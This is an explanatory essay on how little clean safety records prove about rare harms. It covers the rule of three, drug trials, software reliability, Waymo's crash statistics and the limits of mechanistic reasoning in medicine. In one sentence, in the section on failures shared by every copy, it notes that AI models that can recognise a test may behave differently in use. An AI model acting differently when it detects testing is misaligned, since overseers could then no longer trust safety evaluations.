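Suppose a drug seriously harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it, but *n* people have taken it in trials and none has suffered the harm. Each person had a 1 − *p* chance of escaping, so the chance that all of them escaped is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with this clean record, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

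(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read that an operation has had no complications, and recommended it for groups of more than 30 patients.

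| People treated without the harm | Highest risk not excluded, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A company that has seen no problems in 3,000 patients has excluded only risks above about 1 in 1,000. If the true risk is 1 in 5,000, a programme of that size has a 55% chance of producing no cases, but there would be about 200 cases among a million users.

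Regulators openly accept this limit. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with Japan and the United States, covers drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It tells companies to expect to treat about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side effect, the guideline concludes that the true one-year risk is probably no more than 3%, as in the first row of the table. It doesn't expect companies to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

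The guideline requires more patients, or longer follow-up, if animal studies, related drugs or the drug's own pharmacology suggest a harm that develops late. It may also require more patients if the benefit is small or uncertain, for instance because the trials measured only a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size instead of survival. Regulators can therefore use a known mechanism to decide which harms to look for, but the guideline doesn't automatically require more patients when the mechanism is unknown.

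The rule of three applies to harms that people would recognise from a single case. But many harms are also common without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 163,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thalidomide's effect on limbs was easier to notice, even without a trial, because so few babies are normally born with such injuries.

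Some statisticians think the rule throws away useful information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that researchers should combine the clean record with what they already know about the risk, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If 27,000 people have taken closely similar drugs without the harm, one might add them to the 3,000 in the trials and lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. That seems sensible if the drugs are alike in whatever causes the harm. But troglitazone and rosiglitazone were chemical relatives with quite different side effects, so researchers have to justify counting the other patients, which again requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

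### Software that must almost never fail

The same arithmetic applies when engineers test software by watching what it does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered systems, such as aircraft controls, that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this standard would fail about once in 10 billion hours. They calculated that testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

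Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. Programmers can fix each fault as it appears and then extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a flight system that handles ten inputs a second, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faster testing works for some slow systems, but not for flight controls, which receive inputs much more often. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait is about 16 months.

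Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the answer most versions produce. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same input only once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students had written separately to one specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. This was far more often than independent failures would allow, evidently because the students had found the same parts of the problem hard.

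*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* recounts that Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In one of their arguments, an observer knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing. On a simple assumption about the observer's prior ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

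Airlines fly safely with software. Besides running test flights, engineers can read the code, check it against a specification and control how programmers write it. Butler and Finelli also doubt that modelling a program's internal structure gives a trustworthy figure for its reliability. Still, these checks can find faults that testing would miss, and they are much harder to apply to a trained network because no programmer wrote its weights.

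### The record of driverless taxis

Most technologies don't need to be nearly as reliable as flight controls. A driverless car might be worth releasing if it is merely safer than a human driver. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least that safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation well known in *Driving to safety*. Covering that distance seemed impractical at the time. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, according to a RAND estimate cited in *Automated Driving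 System Safety* (2020), though that paper criticises the estimate for using a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few.

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven almost the first of these distances. Its taxis use trained neural networks, and the public has to judge them mainly by their results. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

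| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Counts this small are uncertain, but luck alone is very unlikely to explain such a gap. The advantage is smaller in some types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

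Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo and to human drivers, so the comparison depends on how well the company matched the two. It used police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It couldn't adjust for the time of day. It also raised the human injury figure, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Some of its taxis are empty between fares, which leaves fewer people to injure. But an airbag opens whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that open an airbag is just as large.

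The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco.

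IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage and no federal rule requires them to. The good record therefore covers only one firm, which chose to share its data. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, limits its conclusions to the cars studied and warns that reading reports one by one will become unworkable as fleets grow.

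Critics also dispute the use of the average human driver as the standard. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog considers it far too low a bar. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable but says that nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Quartz (2026) reports other objections, including that the taxis drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The data also include hardly any driving in snow, by either the taxis or the humans.

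The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than the average driver would on the same streets. They are much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo doesn't report separately because its taxis haven't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The total mileage also combines many versions of the hardware and software. A strict test would restart the count after every update, and no version would stay in use long enough to finish it. Waymo instead approves each new version through simulations and other engineering checks, then uses the crash record to check that process. Trust in the newest version therefore rests partly on its resemblance to the older ones.

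### Failures shared by every copy

In December 2023 a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. The company found that its software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move, and it recalled the software across its fleet. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but the two taxis were running the same software, so both had the same flaw.

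The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, so that knowing one person was unharmed doesn't help predict whether the next will be harmed, beyond what it shows about the general level of risk. This assumption is often reasonable for drug side effects because patients' bodies differ, although a contaminated batch can harm many people at once. The assumption is much less reasonable for identical copies of a program.

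If each car in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, and the failures are independent, about one car fails every day and the company will notice within a week. If instead all the failures come from a single fault, which some rare event triggers in every car at once, each car's daily risk is the same, but the whole fleet fails together about once in 27 years. The company then has a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. If it applies the rule of three to those 3.65 million failure-free car-days, it will conclude that each car's daily risk is below about 1 in 1.2 million, which is less than a hundredth of the true risk.

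Testing more cars doesn't help to find such a fault, because none of them will show it until the same event occurs. Testing the software in more varied conditions would help, as would knowing what it responds to. Even varied tests are reliable only if the software behaves the same way in use, which isn't guaranteed for AI models that can recognise a test.

Trial results are also weaker evidence when patients share even some of the same conditions. Suppose the makers of the retina model try it on 3,000 patients, 100 at each of 30 clinics, and it makes no dangerous errors. Patients at the same clinic share a camera, a technician and a local population, so their results tend to be similar. If the correlation between results at the same clinic is only 0.1, a standard correction divides the 3,000 patients by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of 275 independent patients. The trial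 can then rule out only risks above roughly 1 in 90, instead of 1 in 1,000. And if all 30 clinics use the same brand of camera, the trial doesn't show how the model performs with other brands, however many patients it includes.

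## How good a guide is a known mechanism?

Doctors who know how a drug works can sometimes predict harms that trials were too small to find, as they did with terfenadine. But a technology is not necessarily safer to release once somebody has explained it. Doctors have repeatedly harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations, most of which were partly right.

### Drugs that stopped extra heartbeats

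After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats. Patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, usually because the heart falls into a chaotic rhythm and stops pumping. Cardiologists thought an extra beat could trigger this rhythm, so they expected drugs that suppressed extra beats to save lives. The drugs did suppress them. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients in which a single injection of flecainide stopped every extra beat for at least an hour. Hospitals started monitoring heartbeats in the late 1960s and, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, then treated extra beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped.

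The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally tested the idea. Its researchers enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. They first tried the drugs on each patient and went on only with those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the size of the groups that tested flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, and an average follow-up of 10 months. By then these patients had died:

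| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. They continued testing a third, moricizine, but stopped that too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

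In rough terms, a drug's effect on the risk of death is

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*

Here *a* is how much the drug changes the extra beats, *b* is how much a change in extra beats alters the risk of death, and *c* is everything else the drug does to that risk. Cardiologists had measured *a*. They had inferred *b* from the higher death rate among patients with many extra beats, but the beats may have been mainly a sign of a badly damaged heart. They had also underestimated *c*. Flecainide and encainide slow the electrical signal through heart muscle, and around a scar this can help start the rhythm that doctors were trying to prevent.

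Researchers had already seen a hint of this in 1980, in a small trial of a related drug, lorcainide. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives the results. Among patients still available for recording at six weeks, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent". They attributed the deaths to chance and didn't publish the trial until 1993.

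Doctors may have drawn too broad a lesson from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors stopped using flecainide in many kinds of heart disease, although the trial included only heart attack survivors.

### Chemotherapy, vitamins and an antibody

In the 1980s, many cancer specialists thought they could cure more breast cancer with much higher doses of chemotherapy. In the laboratory, higher doses killed more tumour cells. The main obstacle was that these doses also destroyed patients' bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors addressed this by collecting some of a woman's marrow or blood stem cells before treatment and returning them afterwards. Early studies looked promising, but they had no randomised control group and accepted only fairly fit women.

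Patients sued insurers that refused to pay, and in 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of a woman who had died. Between 23,000 and 40,000 American women had the treatment. Most got it outside a trial, so the trials enrolled patients slowly. In one trial, 32% of women with advanced cancer were alive three years after a transplant, compared with 38% of those on ordinary chemotherapy. A South African trial had reported a large benefit, but auditors found in 2000 that its leader, Werner Bezwoda, had misrepresented the results. Donald Berry and colleagues later pooled 15 trials with 6,210 women whose cancer was at an earlier stage but likely to return. The high doses delayed relapse, so the laboratory reasoning had some basis, but the treatment didn't significantly improve survival.

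The case for beta-carotene, an orange pigment in carrots and other vegetables, looked even better because it had both a mechanism and evidence from people. Beta-carotene can neutralise reactive molecules that damage DNA, and people who ate more of it got less lung cancer. Finnish and American researchers therefore ran a trial of 29,133 male smokers, giving beta-carotene to some of them. Those who took it had 18% more lung cancer and 8% more deaths than those who didn't. In an American trial of 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, the half who took beta-carotene with vitamin A had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths. The organisers stopped that trial 21 months early. A third trial, of about 22,000 American doctors who mostly didn't smoke, found neither benefit nor harm.

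People who eat a lot of vegetables differ from others in many ways, which probably explains the original association. Later animal experiments suggested that high doses of beta-carotene break down into harmful products in lungs exposed to smoke. In terms of the formula, researchers had overestimated the benefit of adding beta-carotene to the diet and missed a harm that depended on smoking.

The mistaken reasoning about TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero, concerned safety. The antibody activates immune cells called T cells through CD28, a protein on their surface. In rats, a similar antibody had mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system, so the company hoped to treat autoimmune diseases. It tested TGN1412 on monkeys whose CD28 has the same binding site as the human protein, and they tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

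In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men the antibody at one five-hundredth of that dose and gave two others a placebo, starting the infusions only minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes, all six were ill as their immune cells released large amounts of inflammatory signals. Their organs began to fail. All six survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

In 2010 British researchers found a likely explanation. The T cells that caused the reaction carry CD28 in humans, but the same type of cell in these monkeys doesn't. The company had compared the protein correctly but did not know that the two species differ in which cells carry it.

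Knowledge of the mechanism could still have helped make the trial safer. A calculation from the antibody's known binding strength would have shown that the first dose would occupy roughly 90% of the men's CD28 receptors. European regulators now advise companies to consider starting with the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect, and to leave time between dosing the first volunteers. When a Russian company resumed testing the antibody, it started at a thousandth of the London dose, and the reaction did not recur.

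### An early warning about Vioxx

Researchers used the mechanism of the painkiller Vioxx to predict a harm before trials demonstrated it. Aspirin and similar painkillers can cause stomach ulcers because they block both main forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase, one of which helps protect the stomach. Merck designed Vioxx to block only the other form, COX-2.

Around the time the drug went on sale in 1999, Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania gave COX-2 blockers to healthy volunteers and analysed their urine. The drugs sharply reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clots. Production of thromboxane, which encourages clots, stayed about the same. The researchers suggested that this imbalance could lead to heart attacks.

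The following year, Merck published a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Counting three cases that the paper left out, 20 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 4 on naproxen, an older painkiller. But Merck had a mechanistic explanation as well. Naproxen reduces thromboxane, so perhaps it had protected the heart and Vioxx had had no effect on it. Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether this explanation was right.

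In a later trial, researchers tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel in 2,586 people, half of whom took a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting problem, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

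FitzGerald's group had good reason to suspect Vioxx five years before its withdrawal, but could not calculate how many people it would harm. Celecoxib, which also acts on COX-2, caused no more heart trouble at moderate doses than naproxen or ibuprofen in a trial of about 24,000 patients, and it remains on sale. The biochemistry would have been most useful as a reason to run a large trial of heart risks much sooner.

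### Do better-understood drugs succeed more often?

These famous cases don't show how often mechanistic reasoning works. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Eric Minikel and colleagues compared thousands of drug programmes by whether human genetic evidence linked the drug's target to the disease it was meant to treat. For example, people born with a disabled copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, which suggested that a drug blocking the PCSK9 protein might prevent heart attacks. Programmes with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first human trials to the market.

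If 10% of programmes without genetic support succeed, about 26% of those with it would succeed, and nearly three-quarters would still fail. The higher success rate still makes a positive trial result more trustworthy. Suppose the same percentages of drugs really work, and a trial detects 90% of working drugs and wrongly passes 2.5% of useless ones. About 20% of positive results would then be false without genetic support, compared with about 7% with it.

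Genetic support is a special kind of mechanistic evidence, and the cardiologists who relied on extra beats had nothing comparable. Parents pass one of their two copies of a gene to a child more or less at random, so comparing people with different versions is something like a natural trial. Researchers can see what a change in the target does to a whole person over decades, including some of the side effects.

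Chemists also find useful drugs without starting from a target. In *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced the origins of 259 drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. Of these, 75 worked in a new way, including 50 small molecules, the kind of drug usually found in a pill. Researchers discovered 28 of the 50 by testing compounds for a useful effect on cells or animals, and only 17 by choosing a target and looking for a molecule that acted on it, even though the industry was concentrating on targets at the time. Among the 164 drugs that followed an established approach, more came from work on a known target (83) than from screening for effects (30).

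The counts don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many projects of each kind failed. They also depend on the definitions and dates used. Jörg Eder and colleagues (2014) examined 113 drugs with new mechanisms approved between 1999 and 2013, and traced 78 to a target. Still, it makes sense that targets are most productive once somebody has shown in patients that acting on them helps.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

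The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation can mislead because vegetable eaters, for example, may get less cancer for a reason unrelated to vegetables. Even when a mechanism is known, another may cancel it out or overwhelm it, as in CAST.

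Taken strictly, this Russo-Williamson thesis seems too strong. Doctors had good evidence that lithium worked long before they had an accepted explanation of how. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate among the mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many colleagues rejected his explanation, which involved particles from corpses, and there was not yet a germ theory to provide a better one. Under the strict thesis, they could rightly say that he hadn't established his claim, but more women died because they waited.

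Phyllis Illari replied in 2011 that the thesis concerns what the evidence is about, not how researchers obtained it. Researchers may need evidence that some mechanism exists without needing to know its details, and a good trial can provide some of that evidence. On this reading, lithium no longer counts against the thesis, but the thesis also becomes much less demanding, because a regulator could accept it in full and still approve a drug that nobody can explain.

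In *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011), Jeremy Howick defends the field's usual ranking of randomised trials above reasoning from mechanisms. He argues that we seldom know the whole chain from a treatment to an outcome that patients care about, and that bodies often respond to interference in unexpected ways. A good comparison between treated and untreated people includes the effects of all these responses, known or not. Howick would still count mechanistic reasoning as evidence if the chain has no important gaps and the reasoning allows for the body's complexity. That sounds right, but the test is easier to apply in hindsight, since many cardiologists in 1985 would have said that their reasoning passed.

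Brendan Clarke, Donald Gillies and colleagues, including Russo and Williamson, replied in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2014) that medicine should weigh the two kinds of evidence together, without ranking one below the other. Researchers use mechanisms to design and interpret trials and to decide whether the results apply to other patients. Howick, with Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, had already questioned the last use, because a mechanism may work differently in the new group, as TGN1412's did.

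An experiment from 2001 supports Clarke and colleagues on interpretation. Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had had blood infections, divided them at random and had someone pray for one group, years after the patients had left hospital. The patients in that group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. He published this in the Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*. Hardly anybody concluded that prayer can change the past, because no known mechanism would allow it. But doctors rejected Semmelweis's findings out of the same instinct. It is safer to dismiss a result because it contradicts well-tested physics than because nobody has yet thought of an explanation.

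The two camps would agree on most approvals. Both would want a trial of a heart drug before doctors gave it to thousands of people, and both would look harder at a surprising result. They disagree most when there is no good trial, and regulators have had to make decisions in such cases.

### When a measurement replaces the outcome

Finding out whether patients live longer often takes too long, so companies measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size. Using a surrogate relies on the same reasoning that CAST tested. It works if changing what the surrogate measures also changes the outcome, and if the drug has no serious effects by other routes. Regulators are fairly comfortable using blood pressure as a surrogate, because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

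The FDA also accepts less certain surrogates for drugs that treat serious diseases, under a route called accelerated approval. It created the route in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company normally has to run another trial to confirm that benefit. Since the end of 2022, the agency has been able to require that this trial be under way before approval.

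In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an antibody for treating Alzheimer's disease. People with the disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains, and rare inherited mutations that increase amyloid cause the disease early in life. Aducanumab clears much of the amyloid. The maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. When it analysed the complete data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose had swelling in the brain, usually without symptoms.

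The FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency then approved the drug because it reduced amyloid, and three of the advisers resigned. Medicare restricted payment for the drug, few patients took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024 before completing the confirmatory trial.

A similar antibody, lecanemab, did better. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023, also because it removed amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 people, those taking it declined 27% less over 18 months than those taking a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on the same scale, and the agency granted full approval that July. So clearing amyloid probably helps somewhat. But the drug reduced amyloid greatly and slowed decline only a little, and doctors still argue about whether families would notice the difference.

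Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed a larger sample, 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had confirmed a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 20 of them. Some of the others may be useful, since a missing result isn't proof of failure, but patients had been taking the drugs for years without knowing whether they helped.

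### Treatments designed for one patient

Some diseases affect too few people for any company to run an ordinary trial. A baby known as K.J. was born with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to dispose of ammonia. Researchers designed a treatment to correct a single letter in one copy of the faulty gene. According to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*, they tested it in cells, mice and monkeys and had it ready in about seven months. K.J. received infusions at about seven and eight months of age. Afterwards he could eat more protein on half the dose of his ammonia medicine, and he got through viral infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. He had no serious side effects, although his liver enzymes rose temporarily.

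Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, used his case as a model for approving such treatments. King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025) summarises their five criteria, which K.J.'s case met to different degrees:

| What the developer should show | K.J.'s case |
|---|---|
| A specific biological fault clearly causes the disease | Mutations in the CPS1 gene |
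| The treatment addresses that fault | It was designed to correct one of his mutations |
| Doctors know how the disease develops without treatment | Ammonia builds up and can be fatal |
| The treatment reached its target and changed it | Shown in animals, but doctors took no sample of his liver |
| Patients improve | He needed less medicine and could eat more protein |

The argument from mechanism is much stronger here than it was in CAST. A missing enzyme causes the disease, so doctors don't have to guess whether restoring it would help. They still have to find out whether the treatment corrected enough cells and whether it altered DNA anywhere else.

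In February, the FDA released draft guidance based on the proposal, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It had dropped the word "pathway", and Arnold & Porter point out that the legal standard stays the same. A developer still needs an adequate study plus confirmatory evidence, but the study can be small and can compare patients with records of how the disease normally develops instead of with a randomised control group. The first study in humans may also be the decisive one. The developer must show that neither other treatments nor the disease's natural fluctuations could reasonably explain the improvement, and should expect to collect more evidence after approval.

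K.J.'s doctors used expanded access, which lets patients receive experimental treatments. King & Spalding note that the FDA very rarely refuses such requests, so one objection to a new route is that K.J. didn't need it. But under expanded access a company can charge a patient only its direct costs, so it has little reason to develop the next treatment. Approval would presumably let it charge a commercial price.

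Critics worry more about how widely the framework will be applied. In Gardner and Lim's *What the shutdown's end means for FDA* (2025), Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen called it an appropriate approach for individual patients whose diseases have well-understood causes. Prasad and Makary, however, had written that it could extend to common diseases. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the framework for very rare mutations but object to this wider use, which they fear would inappropriately lower the agency's standards. Their concern seems justified, because companies can usually run randomised trials for common diseases, and those diseases seldom have a single known cause.

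Even with a rare disease, one patient's recovery can be hard to interpret. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* describes milasen, a drug made for a single child with a fatal brain disease, whose effectiveness remained uncertain. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE), whose members study the effects of drugs in large populations, wants the FDA to require more than a plausible explanation. In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2026) argues that proving a drug hit its target isn't enough to confirm a benefit, and that developers should show how any biological measurement relates to patients' health.

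ISPE also asks how far evidence from one version of a treatment should count for another. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, and Maarika Kimbrell, a former FDA official, raised the same question and want the agency to specify what two versions must have in common, according to *Former officials propose changes to FDA's plausible mechanism pathway* (Craven, 2026).

In October 2026 the FDA gave a partial answer for gene editing in another draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*. A developer would define in advance which parts of a treatment may change, such as the guide molecule that leads the editor to a particular mutation. After approval, the developer could add versions within those limits using existing clinical evidence and new laboratory tests, sometimes without another clinical trial. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants* explains that the versions must aim for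 the same result in the same gene, and that larger changes would need further review. The developer would still have to check every combination of guide and editor for unintended edits, because a guide that finds the right mutation may also match DNA elsewhere.

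## What does waiting for an explanation cost, and when is it worth it?

Doctors have harmed patients by waiting for an explanation, as well as by acting on a convincing one. Semmelweis's colleagues in Vienna are the usual example of waiting, and his records are detailed enough to estimate how many women died as a result.

### Handwashing in Vienna

The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, and which one a woman entered depended mostly on the day she arrived. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, midwives in the second. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) reports that about 10% of mothers in the first clinic died of childbed fever, an infection that spreads to the blood after birth, compared with little more than 3% in the second. In 1847 the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after cutting his finger during an autopsy, and his body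 showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Doctors and students often went from autopsies to births, while midwives didn't perform autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors and students were carrying something from the corpses on their hands, and the chlorine washing began at the end of May.

Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, give the death rates that followed:

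| Period | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 1847 | 3.04% | 0.97% |
| 1848 | 1.27% | 1.33% |

Progress stalled in the autumn of 1847 because the doctors were washing only when they entered the ward. They examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then twelve others, eleven of whom caught the fever. Semmelweis then made them wash between patients as well. The second clinic's rate in 1848 was also below its earlier average, so other causes may explain part of the improvement, but the gap between the clinics had disappeared.

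The first clinic handled 3,556 births in 1848, and 45 of the mothers died of childbed fever. At a death rate of 7%, which is lower than the average before handwashing, about 250 would have died. Handwashing therefore probably saved around 200 women a year in this clinic. Semmelweis's superior did not renew his appointment, and he left Vienna in 1850. His successors kept up the washing half-heartedly, and in 1854 the death rate reached 9.1%.

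Historians disagree about how far the lack of an accepted mechanism explains the resistance to Semmelweis's handwashing. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates an 1850 editorial from the *Gazette médicale de Paris*, whose writer accepted that deaths had fallen after the handwashing began but not that it was the reason, since outbreaks of childbed fever came and went by themselves. Johann Klein, who ran the first clinic, made the same objection. Both men doubted the effect itself, which a randomised trial could have tested without any theory of how handwashing worked, but doctors didn't run such trials until the next century. The objection was fair in 1847, because the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 1–2% to as much as 30%. It was much weaker once a full year's figures were available, since between 238 and 521 women had died in each of the earlier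 years.

Scholl thinks the mechanism mattered more. Critics doubted that anything could pass from the womb into the blood of a healthy woman. Semmelweis tried to show that it could by putting infected matter into the wombs of nine rabbits. His ally Joseph Skoda wrote that if these experiments succeeded, collecting more statistics would be less important. Kadar and Croft reply that the experiments were meant to rule out coincidence. Both could be right, because demonstrating a mechanism makes coincidence less plausible.

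Lynøe and colleagues suspect that Semmelweis would have done better without a theory. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the matter under a doctor's fingernails was too little to kill anyone, and that the figures might be due to chance. If Semmelweis had presented only the washing and the deaths, as a "black box procedure", Levy could not have raised the first objection. Many doctors adopted the washing while rejecting the theory. Doctors also had a motive to disbelieve the results that no explanation could remove, since accepting them meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (Tulodziecki 2013) also argues that Semmelweis reasoned less well than his admirers assume. The missing mechanism was probably one obstacle among several, and perhaps not the largest.

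### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a useless or harmful product, or refuse or delay one that would have helped. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. For a trial of a given size, a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. A larger trial can reduce both, but patients wait longer for the results.

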